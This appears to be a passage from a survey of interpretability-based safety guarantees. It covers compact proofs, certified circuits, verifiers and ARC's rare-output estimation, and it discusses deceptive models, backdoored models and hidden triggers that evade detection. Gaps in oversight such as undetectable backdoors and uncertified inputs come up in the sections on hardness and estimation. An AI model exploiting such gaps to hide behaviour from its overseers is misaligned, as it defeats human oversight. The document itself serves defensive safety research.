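Bounding the errors may also become easier. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the strongest neuron activations in each layer and trained one linear correction to the output. This simple replacement predicted the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. Evidently, transcoders use some of their features to reproduce details that have little effect on behaviour.

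*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces an MLP layer with many linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time, and reports a clearly better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieve. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe a closely related design, which they were still developing, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. But each unit in these designs applies a whole matrix, whereas a transcoder feature has one reading vector and one writing vector. The connection between two units is therefore no longer a single number, which makes the weights harder to read.

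Releasing the replacement model instead of the original would remove the problem of error between the two. The developer would still have to account for the replacement's attention layers, its interference weights and any deception that no feature represents.

A compromise would be to keep the original model and run the transcoders beside it. On every input, the system could compute the actual error in each layer and decline to answer if any error exceeded $\delta$. The system would then enforce the bound that the proof assumes, and a scrambled request that produced mostly error would get no answer. Running the transcoders would take extra compute, and $\delta$ would have to be large enough to let ordinary text through. With average errors of 11.5% or 21.7%, such a $\delta$ would be far too large to prove anything about a pathway with a small margin.

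## Turning an interpretation into a proof

The bounds in the previous sections are useful only if somebody can prove them. Researchers have done this for very small networks by working out how the network solves its task and basing a proof on that explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They proved lower limits on how often each transformer answers correctly, with far less computation than running it on every list.

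### A program and a theorem

A *compact proof* combines a computer program with a theorem. The program $C$ takes a model's weights and returns a number. The theorem guarantees that this number never exceeds the model's true average score, whatever the weights are:

$$C(M) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(M(x))\big] \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ with the given architecture}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is the model's accuracy over all possible inputs. To prove something about a particular model, the researchers run $C$ on its weights. The proof then consists of the theorem and a record of the run. The theorem is the same for every model, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

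Because the theorem covers all weights, a wrong interpretation can't make the proof invalid. Suppose the program is designed for a model that attends mostly to large numbers. If the model does something else, the program would still return a correct lower limit, but probably one close to zero. By contrast, an analyst who misreads virtual weights or feature labels can reach a false conclusion without noticing.

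Two simple programs can compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy without any interpretation. One always returns zero, which is true of any model but useless. The other runs the model on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which usually takes too much compute. An interpretation is valuable if it allows a program to prove a bound above zero with less compute than running the model on every input.

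Researchers often test an interpretation by ablation. They delete the parts of a network that the interpretation doesn't explain, or replace them with average values, and check whether the behaviour remains. For a proof, Gross and colleagues instead set the unexplained parts to whatever values would do the most harm. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer ahead by 5. If the unexplained part can shift this lead by at most 2, the right answer still wins by at least 3. If the analyst can only prove that the shift is at most 6, the proof fails, even if the real shift never exceeds 1.

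### How the network finds the largest number

Each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The transformers have one attention head, no MLP, no normalization and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible lists. The models' average accuracy over all lists was 99.92%.

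The network outputs its answer at the last position in the list, where the head attends to all four numbers. The head's attention score for a number rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, and hardly depends on the number's position or on which number comes last. Softmax turns equal differences in score into equal ratios of attention, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. In the list 12, 50, 47, 3, the head gives about 98% of its attention to the 50.

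The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's output score. This works reliably for numbers above about 6, and only about one list in 7,000 contains no number larger than that. The direct route from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, has little effect.

### What each piece of understanding saves

The first big saving comes from attention being a weighted average. Let $w_t$ be the weight that number $t$ receives before softmax scales the weights to sum to one, and let $v_t$ be how strongly copying $t$ favours some wrong answer over the right one. Suppose a list contains two distractors, $s$ and $t$, and the other two numbers contribute $A$ to the top of the average and $B$ to the bottom. If we ignore position, the head favours the wrong answer by

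$$\frac{A + w_s v_s + w_t v_t}{B + w_s + w_t} \;=\; \frac{(A + 2w_s v_s) + (A + 2w_t v_t)}{(B + 2w_s) + (B + 2w_t)}$$

The right-hand side adds the numerators and adds the denominators of two fractions, one for the list with $s$ in both places and one for the list with $t$ in both places. The resulting fraction always lies between those two, so if the model gets both simpler lists right, it must also get the mixed list right.

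So the program only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one distractor. It also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the result only slightly because position hardly affects these models' outputs. That leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million lists. The program saves much more computation by multiplying the weight matrices together once and reusing the results. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of tokens.

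The program then counts the lists that these cases cover. For example, there are $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ lists where the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other three places hold one 50 and two distractors. If 48 of the 50 possible distractors pass the check, the program certifies $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ of these lists. It counts the other 588 as errors, though the model may get most of them right.

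A shorter proof has to avoid checking every distractor separately, and the details of the learned algorithm help it do so. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the worst distractor would typically favour a wrong answer by about 43 if it received as much attention as the largest number. Its effect falls to about 1.1 when it is three steps below the largest number, and to about 0.3 when it is four steps below. Copying the largest number usually favours the right answer by at least 7, so it makes little difference which distractor is present if it is well below the largest number. The sub-cubic proof treats all such distractors as equal to the worst of them, and counts any list with a closer distractor as an error.

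The proof also bounds parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always zero, but adding the separate minimums gives −10, because the first minimum occurs at $y = 0$ and the second at $y = 10$. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums. This step raised the sub-cubic proof's average bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

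| Proof | Understanding it uses | Average bound on accuracy | Operations | Lists not certified as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 0.9992 (exact) | $2^{47}$ | about 13,000 |
| Cubic | Attention averages what it copies, and order hardly matters | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ | about 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | Numbers well below the largest get almost no attention | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | about 5 million |

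The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the sub-cubic proof needs 16 times fewer than the cubic proof. The bounds also get worse, because each simplification discards something true about the model.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take roughly a billion trillion times the computation used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. This is strong evidence that understanding a network can make it feasible to prove a statement about an enormous set of inputs, although the bound leaves about $10^{35}$ lists uncertified.

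### Noise without structure

The remaining difficulty comes from the parts of the weights that look random. The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and nearly all the variation in that product lies along a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number. An analyst can describe that direction easily. But removing the largest components from each matrix leaves a small remainder, and the proof needs to bound how much the product of these remainders could change the difference between two attention scores.

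Gross and colleagues tried several methods on one model. Before the usual scaling, the attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7.

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and measure the result | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each remainder can stretch a vector, then multiply those four figures | 43 |
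| Multiply the overall sizes of the four remainders | 2,732 |

The true change is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring numbers, so it does little harm. A limit of 43 allows a change of six steps, and a limit of 2,732 is useless.

The separate limits are so loose because they assume every matrix stretches the same vector as much as it can, but the direction one matrix stretches most is rarely the one the next matrix stretches most. Multiplying the matrices would account for this, but a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that work. A better method, based on differences between entries, gave a limit of 5.67 when the program could multiply some of the matrices together and 97 when it couldn't. When the researchers used only the version that needed less computation for attention, the average bound on accuracy fell from 0.702 to 0.316.

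Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless errors*, and it should get much worse with depth. Bounding the four matrices separately overstated the effect by a factor of about 23. If the bound loosened by the same factor at each of ten layers, it would end up about 40 trillion times too large. A deep model also has softmax or MLP neurons between its matrices, so an analyst can't find out how the errors combine by simply multiplying the matrices together. Interference weights would be one source of the noise in such a model.

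The remainders had some structure that made the error larger, so they can't be assumed to mostly cancel as random values would. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders' entries with random draws from the same distribution, the largest change was typically about 1.31. The real figure was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The researchers suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, though these would no longer prove anything about every input.

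### From an average to "never"

All the bounds so far concern average accuracy, but a safety claim has to hold for every input. A bound of 0.9531 allows the model to be wrong on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million lists. The model actually gets only about 13,000 wrong on average, but the proof doesn't identify which ones. To rule out every error, the bound would have to be above 0.99999994. For the $10^{4814}$ full-length inputs of GPT-2, it would need more than 4,800 nines after the decimal point.

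The same method can express a "never" claim directly. Let $s_M(x)$ be the amount by which the input to a dangerous action feature exceeds its threshold when model $M$ reads text $x$. The analyst would need a program and a theorem of the form

$$\max_{x \in X}\; s_M(x) \;\le\; C_{\text{never}}(M) \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ with the given architecture}$$

If the program returns zero or less for the model in question, the action feature never fires on any input in $X$.

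The programs for the largest-number task already do most of this. For each case, they compute a limit on how far any wrong answer could beat the right one on any list the case covers. They produce an average only in the final step, when they count the lists in the cases that pass. To prove a "never" claim, the program would return the worst limit among the cases instead of a count. It would also have to cover every input in the set, including lists with close distractors, which the sub-cubic proof counts as errors.

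This small change makes the proof much harder. When a few cases fail, an average bound drops slightly, but a "never" claim fails. The analyst could restrict the claim to the 16 million or so lists that the cubic proof certifies, on which the model provably makes no mistakes, but an attacker would then choose from the others. Gross and colleagues point out that their case-by-case limits also give a bound for any other distribution of inputs, including an attacker's, but that bound is zero if the attacker sends only uncertified lists.

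Another option is to choose an event that the model avoids by a wider margin. A network that sometimes confuses 49 with 50 might still never answer 10 when the largest number is 50. Similarly, it may be easier to prove that a model never sends a payment without approval than that it never misunderstands a request about payments. Gross and colleagues didn't try to prove such weaker claims.

### A proof for every input of a tiny task

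Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did later produce a bound of 100% in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Their proof has the same form as the argument that transfers a conclusion from a replacement model to the original. The program uses the interpretation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. The algorithm is so symmetrical that the right answer outscores the next best by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to find the margin. The program then bounds how far the real network's output scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must give the right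 answer. For one example network, this was true of all 14,400 inputs, which proves that the network never makes a mistake.

All 100 networks were almost perfectly accurate, but the bound was at least 95% for 45 of them and close to zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the proposed algorithm. For example, some lacked some of the neurons it requires. A failed proof can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the network misbehaves.

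The proofs also exposed a weakness in ordinary interpretability experiments. An earlier study had proposed a different explanation of these networks and supported it by changing parts of them and observing the effects. When Wu and colleagues turned that explanation into a proof, the bound was zero for every network. They also repeated the experiments on a network to which the explanation could not apply, and the results still appeared to support it. Researchers check attribution graphs with similar experiments, so success in them may be weaker evidence than it appears.

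*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from this conflict between explanations and compares four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. It calls compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many of those criteria. The method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, whereas an attribution graph can look convincing without being either.

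Brute force took only 2.2 seconds on these networks, compared with 0.75 seconds for the compact proof, so nobody needed the proof to find out whether the networks work. The study is valuable because it shows, in at least one case, that an interpretation can be turned into a guarantee for every input.

### Proofs for MLPs and crosscoders

A proof about a language model would have to cover MLP layers, which the largest-number transformers lack. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a 512-neuron MLP in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but had checked how it turns one into the other by running every input.

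Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes a rectangle under a suitable wave-like curve, and the sum of the rectangles' areas is close to the area that the network needs. A standard argument from calculus gives an upper limit on the error, because a curve with a slope of at most 2 can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. The limit depends on the widths of the rectangles, which come from the weights, and it holds for every pair of numbers. The time to compute it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

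The resulting limits on the error were between 0.48 and 0.70 of the integral's average size, depending on the wave's frequency, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The limits were 11 to 16 times the actual errors, even for one layer with an unusually tidy mathematical explanation. The proof bounds the error in the MLP's main calculation, but it doesn't establish that the network's answers are right.

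In these studies, people had to devise a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a recipe that people could in principle reuse on any model with a trained *crosscoder*. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers. The recipe puts an upper bound on the reconstruction error one layer at a time. As with transcoders, each layer can amplify the error from earlier layers and add some of its own, because the features at one layer don't exactly predict those at the next.

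Much of the new error comes from features that meet at the same neuron. Understanding every combination would take too long, so the recipe follows only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's input from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by about 20%.

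The recipe gives meaningful limits inside a single MLP layer but none for the complete model, and it doesn't yet fully handle attention or normalization. Even if it did, the planned theorem would again limit only an average, the model's loss on a dataset. The researchers also found a result relevant to safety in a model deliberately trained to respond maliciously to a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger, even though the crosscoder was not trained on any text containing it. This might help detect a hidden trigger, but only when someone runs a prompt that contains it.

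No compact proof has yet used a transcoder. The closest work is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), which uses automatic verifiers to bound the gap between GPT-2's MLP layers and their transcoders, one layer at a time and only near given inputs.

### How hard verification is in general

Some "never" claims about neural networks may have no short proof. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a specified kind of output is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network could therefore also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems quickly.

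One of these, 3-SAT, asks whether a set of true-or-false statements can satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check a condition:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

A network can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle in which each condition requires at least one of several statements to be true. Each input x is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. For each condition, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the statements is true and 0 if none is. (If a condition requires a statement to be false, $1 - x$ replaces $x$.) The network then adds up these values. The total never reaches the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Most complexity theorists expect that some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof that they are unsolvable.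 If so, some true claims about what a network never does have no short proof either.

Nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions, and these results concern only the networks that are hardest to check. Networks aren't trained to encode difficult puzzles, and the largest-number transformers were much easier to check than their number of inputs would suggest. But a malicious developer could make checking hard on purpose. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from one without a backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

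### Whether AI can write the proofs

According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the main obstacle to larger proofs is that someone must write a proof by hand for each model and task. Gross and colleagues needed dozens of pages of theorems and algorithms for a one-layer network, and tried 102 ways of building the proof. Their theorems also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, and closing that gap would be tedious.

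Language models can now write proofs that a computer can check, so they could take over much of this work. But Gross and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that people had formally verified very few large software projects, and none comparable to a large transformer.

Machine checking also reduces the need to trust the AI. A small, well-tested program verifies every step, so a mistaken or dishonest prover can't get a false proof accepted. This partly answers Olah's worry about relying on AI to audit AI. People would still have to check that the theorem is about the right model and event, and that its features are labeled correctly.

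Ordinary software is easier to verify than a neural network. Programmers have reasons to expect their code to work, and a proof can often follow those reasons. When the code is wrong, they can fix it and try the proof again. The equivalent for a neural network would be to change its weights, or to train several networks and keep one with a good proof. Training several networks would have worked for the rearrangement task, where nearly half had bounds of at least 95%, but it would be extremely expensive for a leading language model.

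AI provers should therefore make it much easier to write theorems, deal with rounding and try thousands of proof strategies, compared with the 102 that Gross and colleagues tried. They may also find structure that people have missed in the apparently random parts of the weights. But a lack of labour only partly explains why the limit on the error is 43 when the error itself is 1.85. If the errors stay small only because of the way thousands of particular numbers happen to combine, there may be no shorter proof than doing the whole calculation.

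## Proving less: limited input regions and estimated probabilities

An analyst who can't prove a claim for every input can make a weaker one. One option is to prove the claim for a small set of inputs, such as slight variations on one image. Another is to estimate how often the model fails across a whole distribution of inputs.

### How a verifier bounds a network

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the set produces that output. It usually starts with a range for each input number and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer.

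Olah's absolute-value layer with a single input computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never on together, but calculating each neuron's range separately ignores this.

Better verifiers bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a single number. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds $(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$, so

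$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

The $x$ cancels, which gives the exact answer. In deeper networks these lines are often too loose as well, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off. Neither case needs to approximate that neuron. Splitting on every undecided neuron would make the result exact, but 30 such neurons give about a billion cases. Verifiers therefore split on a few neurons at a time and return "unknown" if they run out of time. A wider input region leaves more neurons undecided, so verifiers work best on small regions.

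### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits in small image networks. A circuit here is a subset of the network's components that can reproduce the network's output when the other components are set to zero. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit's score for the correct class stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's score on every image in a region around each example. To get this proof, the researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input.

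They compared this with the usual search, which checks the match only on the example images. In three of the four networks, the components were filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole image.

| Task | Components in the network | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary circuits that matched throughout the region | Average circuit size, ordinary and certified | Average time for the certified search |
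|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | ±0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | ±0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | ±0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | ±0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed to match the network on some input very close to the images used to find them. The certified circuits all matched it on all of those nearby inputs and had only a few more components. This is good evidence that, even in a tiny network, a circuit can match on the sampled inputs and fail very close to them.

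The regions are extremely small. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the region around one handwritten digit contains about one part in $10^{1332}$ of all possible images of that size. Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so on the same scale the traffic-sign region would contain no ordinary image other than the original. Widening the regions makes the circuits less useful as explanations because they then include most of the network. At ±0.05, the certified circuits for digits included an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons, and at ±0.01 the circuits for runway images included an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters.

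The certificate also limits only the score for the correct class, so the circuit and the network could still choose different answers. Hadad and colleagues partly addressed this in another test on digits, which required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. In that test, 73% of ordinary circuits and, again, all the certified ones passed.

Setting the other components to zero is questionable because they may never all be zero in the working network. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments on *patching*, which means replacing activations outside the circuit. The circuit processed the original image while the other components took any combination of values that some image in the region could produce. If the output stays within the tolerance for all these combinations, the other components can't change the score by more than the tolerance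 under those conditions. A safety analyst would want to prove something close to this about a deception feature and an action.

The researchers found circuits by setting the other components to zero or to their averages, and between 33% and 63% of these circuits passed, depending on the task. The certified searches took 3 to 90 minutes. For the small photographs, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, and the verifier ran out of time on 31% of the checks of ordinary circuits.

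### Whether a circuit is as small as possible

Removing one component at a time can stop while a smaller correct circuit still exists. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs $x_2$, one of its two binary inputs. The network combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component computes $x_2$, and two others both compute $x_1$. These three form a correct circuit because the copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a correct circuit with a single component.

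The researchers prove that the search can't get stuck in this way if a matching circuit still matches whenever components are added to it. This is guaranteed if the patching region includes the input region and any activations that occur for some of the components can occur alongside any that occur for the rest. The condition is demanding, and even the two neurons in the absolute-value network don't satisfy it, because each can be on but no input turns on both.

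Under the same assumption, they can set a lower limit on circuit size. They look for small sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks the match. Every matching circuit must contain at least one component from each of these sets, so it can't be smaller than the smallest group of components that includes at least one from every set. In an experiment on 50 images of digits, some circuits from the simple search were exactly this size.

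Even the smallest circuit isn't a complete account of what the network uses. In the XOR example, the component that computes $x_2$ is a correct circuit alone. So is a pair of other components, one computing $x_1$ and one computing $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. The two circuits share no components, so finding one does not show that the network doesn't use the other. For the same reason, an analyst couldn't conclude that the network doesn't use a deception feature just because a small circuit without it reproduces the output.

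### Circuits that survive a change of examples

An analyst usually finds a circuit from a set of examples, and replacing a few examples can change which components the search selects. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against this. They used ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image classifiers far larger than the networks above, and selected from 3,840 channels (the outputs of filters).

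Their method can use any circuit-finding algorithm. It runs the algorithm 1,000 times, and for each run it deletes each example image with probability 0.6. A channel enters the circuit if the results show, with 99.9% confidence, that the algorithm would select it in more than 95% of such runs.

This gives a guarantee against the replacement of any one example. The method deletes each example in 60% of runs, so replacing one can affect at most 40% of them. A channel selected in 95% of runs would still appear in at least 55%, which is a majority. Two replacements could affect up to 64% of runs, so the channel could lose its majority.

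The certificate therefore covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. (Strictly, the theorem covers fewer than one change, but the argument also works for one.) The proof shows only that a majority of runs would still select the channel, so repeating the whole procedure might give less than 95% agreement and leave the channel out. *Certified Circuits* suggests in an appendix that a meaningful guarantee would cover five or more changes. To cover five with the same 95% threshold, the method would have to delete about 89% of the examples in each run.

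The certificate doesn't limit what the circuit or the network does on any image, or establish that they agree. Anani and colleagues tested performance separately. With the best of three scoring methods, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 correctly classified 96% of images of their own class using 34% of the channels. The ordinary circuits correctly classified 86% using 70% of the channels. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored only 9%.

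These scores are less impressive than they look because the test gave each circuit only images of the class it was built for, so a circuit that always answered "dog" would score 100% on dogs. Accuracy fell to 1% on images of other classes. Anani and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, but a circuit that always gave the same answer would also produce this result. The stability guarantee doesn't depend on these scores. It could be useful for a circuit an analyst had found from a few dozen examples of deception, though the analyst would still need to show that the circuit explains the behaviour.

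### From images to prompts

A region certificate doesn't cover inputs outside its region. That may be acceptable for camera images, where sensor noise causes many small changes in brightness. Text changes only in discrete steps, since changing "approve" to "reject" replaces one vector with another. A small region around a prompt's token vectors would normally contain no other prompt, so the certificate would cover a single text, which the analyst could check by running the model.

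A region wide enough to include every token's vector at every position would cover all prompts of a given length, but the verifier's bounds on it would probably be useless. Regions at an inner layer are more promising, because different texts can produce similar vectors there. Ladner and Althoff computed limits for GPT-2's transcoders over regions of this kind. To turn such a limit into a claim about prompts, an analyst would still have to show which texts produce vectors inside the region.

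Model size is also a problem. The certified search took about 41 seconds for each of the 72 filters in the small-photograph network. At that rate, testing each of the 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take about 39 years for one input region. Each test would also be much harder because the model is much larger.

### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

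The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on estimating failures across a distribution of inputs. Its researchers assume that the unexplained parts of a calculation are uncorrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. They call this the *presumption of independence*, and an argument that relies on it is a *heuristic argument*. In the invented pathway from deception to action, the rest of the action feature's input was estimated at about 0.1 under this assumption, compared with a worst case of 1.5. Assuming independence avoids the very loose limits that a proof gives when there is structureless noise, but it produces an estimate that could be wrong.

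The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains the approach with a problem from number theory. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. The analyst checks 1,000 of them and finds that 600 do. Ordinary sampling would estimate 60%. A heuristic argument starts from 50% and treats the unchecked numbers as unaffected by the checked ones, so it estimates about 50.00001%.

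For many purposes this would waste evidence, but the researchers want a method that never assumes a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, because a deceptive model could behave well on every test. If the share really were 60%, they would expect a structural reason for it, and the analyst would have to find that reason before changing the estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. An analyst could estimate this with about 3 million samples, enough to measure each condition separately, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about $10^{18}$. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the analyst has searched for connections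 between the conditions, because if all three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

The center doesn't expect people to understand the explanations behind its estimates. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. It only has to help an algorithm make accurate estimates, so unlike labelling features, this approach doesn't depend on finding concepts that people recognise.

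### Estimating very rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the center's early methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each distribution, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens whose probability of being the top prediction was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

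Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which deliberately searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is the one the method samples from,

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{event}}\right]$$

For example, if the event happens on one in ten inputs from $q$, and each of those inputs is 100 million times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, the estimate is $0.1 \times 10^{-8}$, or one in a billion.

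The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations without looking for an input that produces the target token. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits the final activation vector from each run into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The other method is simpler and fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

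Importance sampling performed best, followed by QLD, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton still thought methods like QLD worth developing, because importance sampling depends on finding an input that produces the output in question. They describe a model that converts its input into a scrambled 256-bit code, its SHA-256 hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$. A harmful behaviour with a well-hidden trigger could be similarly difficult to find by search.

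Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the methods again on the same data and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their scoring rule could not handle estimates of zero. In practice, the true probabilities would be unknown. Parulekar and Liu used a scoring rule that works without this adjustment, and found that importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but systematically overestimated, especially for the rarest events.

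Parulekar and Liu's own method searches the space of final activations in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. If one in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. When the scoring rule penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the rule penalised underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate.

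For a decision about a catastrophic failure, the second rule seems more appropriate. But although QLD tended to overestimate in these tests, its estimates aren't guaranteed upper limits. The staged method also severely underestimated some probabilities, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to an assumption about how often extreme activations occur.

In all these events, the model produces a single token on random text, which is far from producing a harmful plan in response to a realistic request. Parulekar and Liu mention more realistic work by Angell and colleagues, who estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query, but someone still has to choose that query.

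### Estimates without running the network

The center has since turned to simpler networks, with a more precise goal. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some algorithm can use the weights and a suitable explanation to estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. In 2025 the center reported that it had solved or nearly solved several problems with random parameters, and had made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the second set of weights was trained.

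The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Its method, *cumulant propagation*, carries a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary includes averages, variances, correlations and further quantities, such as a measure of how lopsided a distribution is.

The further quantities matter because averages and variances alone can underestimate the probability of rare events. Suppose 100 neurons each apply ReLU to an independent random number from a standard bell curve. Each neuron's output has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds the 100 outputs with weights of 0.1, so its input has an average of about 4.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. If this input followed a bell curve, it would exceed 7 about 0.13 times in a million. The real distribution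 is slightly lopsided towards high values, so the true figure is about 1.8 times in a million, 14 times higher.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best versions of the method beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. They also sometimes came within 30% of the true value for events 100 times too rare for sampling with the same amount of computation. However, they often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised the code for the hardware. The center has since announced a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

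This is a real advance for estimates from weights alone, including those of rare events. But the networks had random weights and no attention, and their inputs were random numbers. Training creates structure that the current summaries leave out, so the algorithm would need an explanation of what to track. The researchers hope to build this explanation during training by recording structure as it appears in the weights. One of them admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the center does not yet fully understand even one substantial example.

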